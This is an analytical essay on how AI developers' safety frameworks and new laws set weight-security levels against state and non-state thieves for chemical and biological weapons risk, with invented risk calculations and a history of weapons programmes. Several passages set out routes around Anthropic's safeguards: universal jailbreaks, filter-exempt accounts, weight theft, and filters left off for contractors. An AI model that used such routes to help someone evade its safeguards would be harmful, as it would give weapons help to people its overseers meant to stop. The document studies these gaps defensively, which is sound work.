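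Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers also define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must update the framework at least once a year, or whenever they make a material change to it. Under this part of the law, one developer could describe security against opportunistic hackers and another security against states, and both would have made the required disclosure. The legislature chose this approach deliberately, and its findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), include an intent "to create more transparency". Disclosure helps outsiders compare developers' choices but leaves those choices to the developers.

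Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York was still considering its own bill when California acted. That bill became the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers don't yet have a record of complying with it.

### Where the lines fall

| Rule | Biological or chemical trigger | Weight security required or recommended | Attackers named | Reason for the limit |
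|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | About RAND's SL3 | Non-state groups and some insiders; excludes states that target the company | States would gain little |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | SL2 plus extra measures | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders | The people helped most are unlikely to be strong thieves |
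| OpenAI, High threshold and 2026 framework | High capability in biology or chemistry | Security controls with no RAND level | Insiders; no type of outside attacker | None |
| EU Code | None; the minimum covers the most advanced models generally | Enough to meet the developer's own Security Goal | Non-state groups equivalent to OC3, insiders and "other expected" attackers | None |
| California, SB 53 | None; developers set their own thresholds | A published description of security practices | "Internal or external parties" | None |

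The two developers that explain why their security requirement stops at non-state attackers both base that limit on who would use the model. The two sets of government rules don't tie their security requirement to weapons at all. The claim that weapons risk in particular calls for non-state protection therefore comes from companies that would have to pay for anything stronger. That isn't evidence against the claim, but European rules that draw the same line don't show official agreement with the companies' reasoning.

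The companies' triggers also affect how high a security level they could ever have to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a higher category for novel weapons, where the people helped could include experts. Google DeepMind has only one CBRN threshold for severe harm, and it concerns people with low to medium resources. A model that was useless to amateurs but very helpful to a state weapons programme might never reach that threshold, so Google DeepMind wouldn't have to consider state-level security for weapons risk. Google DeepMind calls the threshold "level 1", which leaves room for another, but it hasn't published one.

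To measure how much a model helps, Anthropic compares it with a 2023 baseline, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with having no generative AI. None of them compares it with current rival models. But Google DeepMind does consider rival models when it decides on security. It says it may lower its recommended security level if a model can do little more than public models with weaker protection. A model could therefore reach the danger threshold without getting the security that goes with it.

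### How much the agreement is worth

Several organisations agree that security should extend only to well-resourced non-state groups, but they didn't reach that view separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Google DeepMind takes its levels from RAND, adopting the goals of each level but not RAND's lists of specific measures. It also names Anthropic's policy page and OpenAI's framework among the work that informed its own. The EU's drafters reused RAND's description of an OC3 attack and cite the RAND report as an example of guidance that developers can compare their security with.

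An earlier version of the European text probably used RAND's label. METR based an example safety framework on the third draft of the Code, and that example called for "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher requirements for riskier models. METR (2025) later revised the example to match the final Code, and the revised passage calls for protection against "threat actors" instead. If the third draft did contain the label, the drafters removed it but kept the description of the attacker, so the minimum hardly changed.

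OpenAI credits METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, along with general standards for managing risk, and its 2026 framework doesn't mention RAND. Its public framework is also the one with no level for outside attackers. Without RAND's scale and its ready-made boundary between the third and fourth levels, a developer has to describe attackers some other way or leave them out.

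RAND's scale doesn't explain why a rule stops at the third level, because RAND leaves that choice to the developer. For biological and chemical weapons, the only explanations come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both consider the model's likely users, but they rely on different facts. Anthropic argues that a state would gain little from the model, while Google DeepMind argues that amateur weapon makers, who would gain the most, can't steal the weights. If Anthropic is wrong, Google DeepMind's argument could still be true, but it wouldn't justify leaving states out, because it doesn't cover everyone who would gain something from the model.

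## How the people a model would help determine which thieves to stop

Anthropic decides which thieves to stop by working out who would gain most from the model and how they might get a copy without safeguards. It then tries to block those routes.

The people who would gain most from a CBRN-3 model have a basic scientific education and no weapons expertise. Anthropic worries about them because there are so many. It writes that a model able to help them "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage", and it sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

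Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes how the company guards its public service, estimates that people seeking a model's help with biological or chemical weapons would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. To get that much help without being blocked, they would need a jailbreak, an account exempt from the filters, or a copy of the weights. Anthropic therefore requires protection against both misuse and theft by "non-state adversaries".

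For CBRN-4, the same argument points to state attackers instead. Anthropic defined that threshold as the ability to help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists perform roughly as well as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The people helped would be working for a state, which could send its intelligence services to steal the weights. The matching standard, ASL-4, would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries".

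The required security therefore depends on the resources of the people a model would help, not directly on how many people the weapon could kill. This is why a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction can fall under a rule that doesn't require security against theft by states.

For the public service, Anthropic interprets its standard as a duty to find the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It rejects a stricter reading that would cover quite unlikely paths, partly because some of those would be much harder to guard. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to close a path just because it is possible, even if the result could be catastrophic.

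### Why states and insiders are out of scope

Anthropic excludes both state attackers and employees with access to the weights, but for different reasons.

It leaves out states on the expectation that testing "should confirm" that they would gain little. The reasoning is presumably that a government can already hire biologists and chemists, build laboratories and wait years for results, so a model that mainly replaces expertise is worth less to it.

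"Should confirm" is a prediction, which Anthropic can check. Whenever it moves a model up to ASL-3, it must do a follow-up assessment to show that the model is far enough below the next thresholds, including CBRN-4. It did this for Claude Opus 4 and reported that the model didn't need ASL-4.

In its May 2025 amendment, Anthropic justified excluding insiders by arguing that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. Anthropic didn't argue that insiders would gain little from the model. That would have been hard to defend, since an engineer with a computing degree and no training in biology is the kind of person CBRN-3 describes.

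The reasons for excluding states and insiders from the attackers that security must stop would fail in different circumstances. If tests showed that a model greatly helped state weapons programmes, Anthropic would lose its reason for excluding states, but it could still exclude an engineer who acted alone. If jailbreaks became so rare that an unguarded model was more likely to spread through theft, the case for excluding insiders would weaken, but the case for excluding states wouldn't change. Testing the model's knowledge of biology can't settle whether to exclude insiders, because that depends on how well the filters and weight security work.

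### Jailbreak or theft

Anthropic has twice published a list of the ways a would-be weapon maker might get months of help from one of its models. The table compares the company's judgements in May 2025 with those in its February 2026 risk report.

| Route to an unguarded model | Who gets it | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Anyone who can search the web | Most likely | Most likely |
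| Find a universal jailbreak privately | One group | Unlikely | "Plausible", but testers find few |
| Buy a private jailbreak | A few buyers | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Abuse an account exempt from the filters | One group | Unlikely | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
| Steal the weights for one's own use | One group | Very challenging for "the vast majority" of attackers | Very challenging for "the majority" of attackers |
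| Use a stolen copy that the thief has released | Potentially many people | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Anthropic considers the public jailbreak the most likely route. It doesn't rank the others against each other, so theft could be more or less likely than an abused exemption. It also lists a route that gets around the filters with innocent-looking questions, which it thinks is unlikely, and another that it has redacted.

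Three of the judgements, including one about theft, are stated with less confidence in the later report. Some of this may just be editing, but all three changes go in the same direction.

The evidence on jailbreaks comes mostly from people Anthropic invited to attack its filters. In a public challenge on an early version of the filters, Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their jailbreaks tended to produce less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give, although this was partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

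Fifty hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but it is far less than the months of work by a team of ten that RAND associates with a criminal syndicate's operation. One person who succeeds can also spare everyone else the work by posting the result online. Anthropic later used smaller filters on its public service than in the challenge and designed them to block fewer innocent questions, so it warned that they might be easier to beat.

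Anthropic ranks public universal jailbreaks as the first route, but as of February 2026 it knew of no public ones since it introduced improved filters in May 2025. Outside testers had found some privately, and these took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Anthropic ranks this route first partly because it would be so easy without the filters, as it still is for most other AI models. As the filters improve, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

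According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic didn't run its biological weapons filters between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors help improve the model. About 50,000 people could therefore avoid these filters without jailbreaking or stealing the model. Outside companies vetted them, but Anthropic later acknowledged that many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

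The contractors' models may still have refused dangerous requests, as they were trained to do. But Anthropic says that widely known jailbreaks defeat that kind of training on most models, which is why it added filters. The list of exemptions in its February 2026 report, published while the gap was still open, included up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, one for users on classified US government networks, and a few hundred others, but it didn't mention the contractors.

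This supports Anthropic's view that stolen weights are not the most likely way for many people to get a less guarded model. It also weakens the ranking as evidence, because Anthropic itself had left open the largest known gap.

### Working out the added risk

A simple formula brings together the number of people who get the model and the amount it helps each of them:

**added catastrophes per year = number of actors with the model × (yearly chance of catastrophe with the model − yearly chance without it)**

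An actor here is a person or group that would try to use the weapon, or a state programme that might. The difference in brackets is the uplift, expressed as a change in the chance of disaster. States are excluded because the difference would be small, and insiders are excluded because the number of actors would be small.

Nobody knows the right figures. Anthropic says the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The figures in the table are invented to show how the formula works, on the assumption that every catastrophe is equally harmful.

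| Invented case | Actors with the model | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it | Added catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unguarded model is widely available | 200 novice groups | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| A novice group steals the weights for its own use | 1 novice group | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| A state steals the weights for its own programme | 1 state programme | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.001 |

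In the first case, the model raises each group's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, or 0.0009. Across 200 groups, that adds 0.18 catastrophes a year, or about one every five or six years. A theft by one of those groups adds about one every 1,100 years, and a theft by the state adds one every 1,000 years.

The state is the most dangerous single actor in the table with or without the model. Its starting chance is 50 times that of a novice group. But securing the weights can prevent only the risk that the model adds, so the state's danger alone doesn't justify protecting the weights from it.

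The table also shows a problem with Anthropic's argument. Theft by the state adds slightly more risk than theft by the novice group, even though the model makes the group ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe and the state only 1.2 times as likely, because the state's chance was much higher to begin with. To leave states out on these grounds, Anthropic would have to show that the model adds little to the state's chance in absolute terms, not just that it multiplies the novices' chance by more.

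Because it involves wide access, the first case adds 200 times as much risk as one group's theft and 180 times as much as the state's. For the state's theft to add as much risk, the model would have to raise the state's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.5% to 18.5%.

Wide access may last only a short time. In 2025, Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If the risk fell in proportion, wide access would add 0.018 to 0.036 catastrophes a year, still at least 18 times as much as a theft by the state. The true figure would probably be lower, since a group with a months-long project can't get much done if it keeps losing the model's help. On the other hand, the table assumes that each theft succeeds, and most attempts probably wouldn't.

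With figures like these, Anthropic is right to spend more effort on jailbreaks than a single theft would seem to deserve. But the figures don't justify protecting the weights against terrorist groups and not against states. The risk from each theft is about the same, and the state is the more capable thief. A developer could still treat the two differently because keeping states out costs so much more.

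The result depends heavily on the assumption that there are 200 groups. If only two groups wanted to cause a catastrophe in this way, giving the model to everyone would add 0.0018 catastrophes a year, less than twice what the state's theft would add. Anthropic notes that terrorists' chemical and biological attacks have so far been rare, with limited casualties. They could be rare because few groups want such weapons, or because many want them and can't make them. The model would be dangerous mainly in the second case.

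For the same reason, the number of people with access can be misleading. Anthropic's 50,000 contractors add nothing to the formula unless some of them belong to a group that would attempt an attack. A random sample of that size might well include no such person, but a determined group could have one of its members apply for the work.

### When the thief and the user are different people

Anthropic justifies leaving states out by considering only what they would themselves do with the weights. Its list of attackers to stop makes less sense when judged the same way. The list includes hacktivists, corporate spies and organised criminals, few of whom have any obvious wish to make a biological weapon. A gang would be more likely to demand a ransom or look for a buyer.

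Stopping these groups from stealing a model reduces weapons risk mainly if their copy might reach someone else. If Anthropic accepts that possibility for criminals, it should also consider it for states, whose copies could leak or be passed to an ally. In the invented example, a chance of about 1 in 180 that the state's copy became widely available would add as much risk as the state's own use of it.

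Google DeepMind's point that the people a model would help most are probably bad at stealing one applies to Anthropic's argument too. A biology graduate with a grudge is unlikely to get through two-party control. Their realistic options are to jailbreak the model or use a copy that a more skilled thief has made available.

A user with expertise also does not need to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers seven categories of misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have had peaceful or harmful uses, and said that researchers were behind the attempts it had disrupted.

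These cases show that some people seeking worrying help aren't beginners, though they include only users Anthropic noticed and don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. A state laboratory could also open an account through a front company, which would be much easier than stealing the weights but less private than running a stolen copy.

### How much a state would gain

Anthropic predicts that the model would not "meaningfully" increase a state's ability to do harm. The follow-up assessment is less strict than this prediction. It checks whether the model is far enough below CBRN-4, which concerns models that "substantially" help a moderately resourced state programme, so a model could give a state some useful help and still pass.

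Anthropic widened this gap when it rewrote its thresholds in 2026. CBRN-4 had covered novel weapons, faster work on existing ones, and a large drop in technical barriers. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic instead analysed two threats: small groups with limited resources who make known weapons, and better-resourced teams who make novel ones. A state that used the model to make a known weapon faster would fit neither description. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced actors produce novel weapons, but that judgment doesn't cover how much the model would speed up their work on known ones.

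States also differ in how much a model would help them. A government with decades of experience might learn almost nothing, while one that had just started a programme might lack the expertise a model can supply. The record of past state programmes gives some idea of what they lacked. The governments that would gain most may not be the best at hacking, although an ally with better hackers could steal the weights for them.

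A state that can make a weapon usually has strong reasons not to use it, including the threat of retaliation. This is a better argument for a small figure than Anthropic's, which refers to a state's ability to do harm. Anthropic says a catastrophe with a novel weapon would take a serious attempt to develop one, success, and then a deliberate or accidental release. A model mainly helps the attempt succeed.

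Suppose a state programme has a 50% chance of possessing a working weapon, and any working weapon has a 1% chance of being released each year. Multiplying these gives the 0.5% in the table. If the model raised the chance of possessing a weapon to 60%, the product would be the table's 0.6%. Even if the model made a working weapon certain, the yearly chance of catastrophe would rise only to 1%. The theft would then add 0.005 catastrophes a year, which is five times the figure in the table but far below the 0.18 from wide access.

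Terrorists who want mass casualties would presumably use whatever they managed to make, so helping them would lead to harm much more directly than helping a state would. If this is right, a model could be very useful to a state's scientists and still add little to the risk. But the case for leaving states out then depends on their restraint, which no test of the model can measure. That case would be weakest for a government that expected to lose a war or had a poor safety record in its laboratories.

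### Whether a state's weapon would do more harm

The formula counts catastrophes but does not measure their size, which can be included by multiplying each result by the expected harm per catastrophe. In the invented example, the state's theft would do as much expected harm as wide access only if a catastrophe caused by the state were 180 times as harmful as one caused by a novice group. The state's theft is already slightly worse than a single group's, and the difference would grow if the state's catastrophes were more harmful than the group's.

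For known biological weapons, it is fairly reasonable to assume that state and non-state attackers would do equal harm. Anthropic gives priority to agents that could cause a pandemic, even when it considers small groups. Once a disease is spreading from person to person, the damage depends more on the disease than on who released it. The assumption is weaker for chemical weapons, because Anthropic thinks an attacker would probably need many separate attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and a state could carry out more of them.

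Anthropic describes novel biological and chemical weapons as having the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, which caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths by one estimate it quotes. It also expects the people who make novel weapons, for now, to be more sophisticated than those who would make known ones. So the actors with the most resources might also do the most harm per event, and a count of events would understate the risk from them.

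Anthropic's ratings are consistent with this. In February 2026, it rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gave the higher rating to the threat that involves better-resourced actors, even though it believed its best model couldn't yet help them.

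## What state and non-state weapons programmes had and lacked

In its case for leaving out states, Anthropic seems to assume that they already have most of what a model offers. That was true of the Soviet Union but much less true of Iraq or South Africa, whose biological programmes were small and short of specialists. Among non-state groups, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had plenty of money and several university-trained scientists, yet as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed no one.

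### The programmes compared

All these programmes worked in secret, so the figures for staff and money are rough.

| Programme | Main period | People and money | Expertise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, including Biopreparat | 1920s to 1992 | Tens of thousands of people at its height | Leading scientists, engineers and military specialists | Large production capacity; an accidental anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in 1979 |
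| Iraq (biological) | 1985 to 1991 | A small part of a large weapons establishment | Some scientists with foreign doctorates, but few specialists | Filled bombs and missile warheads; never used them |
| South Africa | 1981 to mid-1990s | Small teams in front companies, paid from secret military funds | Doctors, chemists and biologists | Poisons for assassinations; no known weapon for mass casualties |
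| Aum Shinrikyo | 1990 to 1995 | Thousands of members and probably hundreds of millions of dollars | A few people with graduate training | Biological attacks failed; nerve agent attacks killed about 20 people |
| Rajneeshees | 1984 | About a dozen people | A nurse and a basic medical laboratory | 751 people ill; no deaths |
| Al-Qaeda (biological) | About 1999 to 2001 | A handful of people and a very small budget | A microbiologist and a biochemistry graduate | No weapon |
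| Anthrax letters | 2001 | One person, according to the FBI | Decades of work with anthrax in a government laboratory | Five deaths and 17 other people ill |

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its scientists had spent their careers on the subject and had colleagues to ask when they got stuck. A model that could bring a science graduate up to the standard of an ordinary specialist would have helped them little.

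Iraq started from a much lower base. It abandoned its first attempt at biological weapons in the 1970s after a few years of little progress, and began again in 1985 under scientists who mostly had not worked on such weapons before. By the Gulf War of 1991, it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents. United Nations inspectors later considered the designs crude, and nobody knows how well they would have worked. Iraq had far more success with chemical weapons. It used them for years in its war with Iran, and in 1988 it killed thousands of people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

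A military doctor, Wouter Basson, ran South Africa's programme, Project Coast, through companies that hid their link to the army. It produced poisons meant for individual opponents of the apartheid government. Project Coast might have been able to make something larger if it had tried harder, but it was far from being so mature that an AI model could have added nothing.

Among non-state groups, Aum Shinrikyo came closest to the resources of a small state. It owned property and businesses, recruited science graduates, and built a plant intended to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked as planned, so the cult made smaller batches instead. It released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biologists tried repeatedly to kill people with toxins and bacteria, and one of their attacks used a strain too weak to cause disease in people.

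The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had settled in Oregon, had far fewer resources and a more limited aim. They contaminated salad bars with salmonella to make people too ill to vote in a local election. Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties, but the American invasion of 2001 ended its biological project in Afghanistan after only a couple of years.

No non-state group has come near the death toll of Iraq's chemical weapons, and none has caused a biological catastrophe. But the record is small and in some ways misleading. Historians know only about programmes that somebody discovered, defected from or confessed to. War and inspections stopped Iraq's programme, arrests stopped Aum's, and an invasion stopped al-Qaeda's. These programmes might have failed anyway, or they might have needed a few more years to succeed.

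### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had prepared and sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011, a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

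If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attack was neither clearly state nor clearly non-state. He acted without a state's backing, but a state had given him his training, materials and laboratory. He also had far more than the basic scientific education that Anthropic's threshold describes, and presumably had little to learn about anthrax from a model.

The case supports the idea that skill matters more than money. One government scientist with almost no budget killed five people, while Aum killed nobody with biological weapons despite its fortune. The case also shows that expertise built up for a state, even for defence, can end up with an individual whom nobody can deter.

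### Why money wasn't enough

Many experts long assumed that biological weapons were fairly easy to make. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that when he gave talks along these lines, somebody almost always asked why there had been no large attack, and he usually had no answer that satisfied him.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African state programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a non-state group. It argues that biological weapons are slow, difficult and expensive to develop, and that the results have rarely met expectations, however much a programme spent.

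Her explanation relies on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. An experienced biologist can often tell that a culture is going wrong before any instrument shows it, and may not be able to explain how. People usually pass on this kind of skill by working side by side. When the Soviet Union set up a new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it sent experienced staff as well as documents.

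This makes organisation as important as talent. In an earlier article, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme's success depends on how it organises its work, how its managers behave, how its parts fit together, and the social environment around it. A programme can employ excellent scientists and still fail if its researchers never meet the people who have to turn their work into a weapon. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she titles the chapter on the American programme "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure" and the one on the Soviet programme "Failed Integration".

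Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the South African and Aum programmes had the same organisational problems as the large ones, and that these problems are worse in covert programmes. A covert programme has to keep its teams apart, limit who knows what, and avoid asking outsiders for advice, so knowledge spreads slowly inside it.

States therefore had the expertise that non-state groups lacked only in some places and at some times, and they could lose it. A scientist who retires takes tacit knowledge with them, and a government that closes a programme for twenty years can't restart it from the files alone. When Anthropic assumes that a state already has what a model offers, it also assumes that the state's experts are still there and that the right people can talk to them.

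### What this means for written advice

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account could support Anthropic's limit or undermine it, depending on how much of the missing knowledge a model can supply.

If a model supplies only knowledge that people can write down, it would do little for a terrorist group, whose members would still lack the practical skill to follow its advice. It would also do little for a poorly managed state, because better advice doesn't make rival departments cooperate. The rules would then be right to leave out states, but the case for protecting the weights against terrorists would be weaker too. Taken to its conclusion, this view calls the whole weapons trigger into question and gives no particular reason to protect the weights only against non-state attackers.

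Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leans towards this view herself. In a podcast interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she argued that AI doesn't remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. She added that familiarity with the peaceful uses of biological agents doesn't easily turn into the ability to make weapons.

If a model can supply much of the missing knowledge, it will help novices, as Anthropic fears, but it might help a weak state programme more, because such a programme often has most of the other things it needs. Iraq in 1985 had money, buildings, equipment and legal protection for its staff, but was short of people who had done the work before. Al-Qaeda in 1999 was short of nearly everything, so the same help would have brought Iraq much closer to a weapon than it would have brought al-Qaeda.

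Secrecy strengthens this argument. A covert programme can't consult specialists abroad, and any new recruit at home might defect. A stolen model could answer the staff's questions in private. It wouldn't fix a badly run organisation, but it could pass written knowledge between teams that security rules keep apart. Anthropic compares the future role of AI in novel weapons to that of a team of world-class experts who help with design and generate ideas, and a small, isolated programme would feel the lack of such a team most.

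Terrorist groups also work in secret, and a stolen copy would help them in the same way. The history contradicts the simple version of the premise, in which states as a class already have the knowledge and non-state groups don't. It doesn't establish that states would gain more than terrorists in every case.

### Whether the barriers are falling

The strongest objection to the tacit-knowledge account is that it describes the past. None of the programmes in the table had modern biotechnology, and most had no internet. Companies now sell kits and services that do work which once took a trained person months to learn. Buyers still have to use them properly, but the manufacturer now supplies the skill that buyers once needed.

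In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Kathleen Vogel, whom Adalja credits with identifying the role of tacit knowledge in weapons work, interviewed the scientists and found that they had relied on hands-on laboratory skills that other groups struggled to reproduce from written instructions. Her finding contradicts the many commentators who took the experiment as proof that anybody with the sequence could soon do the same.

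That was more than twenty years ago. Unlike a published paper, which gives every reader the same instructions, a language model can prompt a user for details of what went wrong and suggest a correction. Apprentices learn partly through this kind of exchange with experienced colleagues, so some knowledge that experts have called tacit may just be knowledge nobody had bothered to write down. The rest, such as a steady hand or a feel for equipment, still takes practice.

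Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists disagreement over tacit knowledge as one reason the company can't say how far good test results would translate into help with a real project. Anthropic says it limited its analysis to chemical and biological weapons partly because knowledge speeds up their development much more than that of nuclear or radiological weapons, where materials are the main obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that knowledge is the main barrier for biological weapons, but disagrees with Anthropic about how much of it a model can pass on. Controlled tests can partly measure this.

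If the barriers fell, a large state programme would become cheaper and faster, but it could already do most of what it wanted. Novices and weak states could do things that were previously beyond them. The tacit-knowledge debate therefore matters most to Anthropic's premise for governments in the middle of the range, which have a laboratory and a budget but few experts.

### Programmes that may exist now

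The most detailed public account of current state programmes is the U.S. State Department's (2025) yearly report on compliance with arms control treaties, published in April 2025 and covering 2024. Anthropic cites the report's biological weapons chapter as "credible evidence" that secret programmes exist.

The department counts something as a state biological warfare programme only if the country's leaders have approved an effort to acquire, develop or keep agents for possible use as weapons. It names four countries, with different degrees of confidence.

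| Country | What the State Department concluded | How firm the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It maintains an offensive programme and violates the convention | Stated as an assessment, without qualification |
| North Korea | It has a dedicated, national-level offensive programme and violates the convention | Stated as an assessment, without qualification |
| Iran | It hasn't abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | An assessment of intentions; whether its leaders have ordered it to keep this option open is "unknown" |
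| China | It had a programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and recent military research on toxins "raises concerns" | Firm about the past programme; a concern, not a finding of violation, about the present |

Russia fits Anthropic's premise best. The department believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that the knowledge it kept has produced a "highly capable" programme that can make and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. It also reports Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating a military institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. A government like this has the experienced staff that a new programme would lack, although a model might still help them work faster.

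North Korea is harder to classify. The department believes it can edit genes and produce agents for military purposes, and that it "probably" could deliver an agent covertly. But North Korea is still improving its abilities by collaborating with foreign scientists and buying equipment abroad. A programme seeking help from foreign scientists may well have a use for a model.

The department believes that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate research into a capability to make lethal agents if its leaders demand it. For a government that wants this option without an open programme, a stolen model might be an easy way to preserve it. The government could store the model unused for years without the risk of losing expertise when scientists retire, defect or forget what they knew.

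In a short passage on AI, the department says that China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, but "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI and machine-learning tools for work relevant to biological weapons. So the US government seems to think even a state with a large scientific workforce might gain something from AI. But the department doesn't say how much the tools would help. And if public tools are good enough for this work, a stolen model would help only to the extent that it's better than they are.

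Even the firm findings warrant some caution, because the public report gives only a little supporting detail for its conclusions and the underlying intelligence is classified. Russia denies having such a programme, and the convention has no formal inspection system that could settle the matter. American intelligence agencies have been badly wrong on this subject before. In 2002, they judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but the inspectors they sent after the invasion found no stockpile. On chemical weapons, the report refers readers to a separate document, so its findings are not evidence for or against current chemical programmes.

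If the findings are roughly right, they are a problem for limiting the rules to non-state attackers, because Western governments regularly accuse the same four countries of the most serious state hacking. Google DeepMind's point about weak thieves doesn't apply to these governments, which are among the most likely to be able to steal a model, whatever they would gain from it.

### Would a state use the weapon?

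Even if a model helped a weak state programme a lot, fear of retaliation might stop the government from using the weapon. Its enemies can threaten its territory, cities and leaders, whereas a group like Aum, whose leader prophesied the end of the world, has much less to lose.

Iraq's behaviour fits well with the idea that fear of retaliation deters states. It used chemical weapons freely against Iran, which had no comparable means of retaliation, and against Kurdish civilians, who had none. In 1991, when it faced a coalition that included nuclear powers and had warned of severe consequences, Iraq kept its chemical and biological weapons in storage. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason, though there are other possible reasons, such as the speed of the coalition's advance and doubts about whether the weapons would work.

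Contagious weapons have a further drawback for a state, because it can't confine a pandemic to the enemy and would put its own people, economy and army at risk by starting one. This matters because Anthropic gives priority to diseases with pandemic potential. The argument is much weaker for chemical weapons and for diseases such as anthrax, which don't normally spread between people. Despite the risk to its own population, the Soviet Union worked on smallpox and plague, both of which are contagious. Soviet planners may have expected vaccines and distance to protect them, or may have wanted the weapons only as a last resort.

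Deterrence doesn't apply to accidents. In 1979, a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat until 1992. The outbreak didn't keep spreading because anthrax doesn't usually pass from person to person. The same accident with a contagious agent could have been far worse.

A stolen model that helps a state start or expand a weapons programme raises the risk of accidents, because more people handle dangerous material. A new programme's staff would probably also be less careful than an old one's. The model could therefore add to the risk of a catastrophe even if the state's leaders intended no harm abroad.

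Covert use is another problem, since nobody can retaliate without knowing whom to blame. In the Rajneeshee case, health officials first attributed the outbreak to poor hygiene among restaurant staff, and investigators discovered the group's role only about a year later, after its leaders fell out. In the anthrax case, the FBI had the letters and the spores but still spent years pursuing the wrong scientist. A government could hope to hide its role better, particularly with a disease that also occurs naturally.

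States already use rare poisons against individuals. Giordano (2026) recounts in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that European governments, at the 2026 Munich Security Conference, blamed Russia for killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin associated with poison dart frogs. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, so governments took about two years to accuse Russia publicly. Stricker (2026), writing for an American think tank, calls for inspections, new sanctions, and suspending Russia's voting rights in the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. These are real penalties, but a government might well decide to accept them.

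Assassinations weaken the claim that states can always be identified and punished, but they kill few people, so they aren't evidence that a state would risk a pandemic. The Asia Business Daily reported that a March 2026 US hearing on security threats included a warning that North Korea could use its biological and chemical weapons in a conflict or in covert attacks.

Deterrence is also weakest when a government expects to fall anyway, because its leader then has little reason to worry about retaliation or about what a disease will do to the country afterwards. Syria's government used chemical weapons repeatedly during the civil war that began in 2011, including after the United States warned that this would cross a red line. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors in the 1990s that commanders in the Gulf War had advance permission to fire their chemical and biological missiles if Baghdad came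 under nuclear attack.

The historical record is therefore a stronger reason to leave Russia's established programme out of the calculation than to leave out states in general. A weak programme in an insecure country could gain a lot from a model and might have fewer reasons for restraint. Anthropic could still be right that the added risk is small, since few governments are in this position and almost none of them would benefit from a pandemic. But that argument depends on their restraint rather than on what they already know.

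## Measured help to people without expertise

Anthropic's trigger for stronger security refers to people with a basic scientific education, and researchers have tested how much AI models help such people. Some give the model a biology exam, others ask novices to write plans with its help, and a few have had novices work in a real laboratory. Models now beat specialists on some of the exams, and novices write noticeably better plans with their help. But in the only large laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it.

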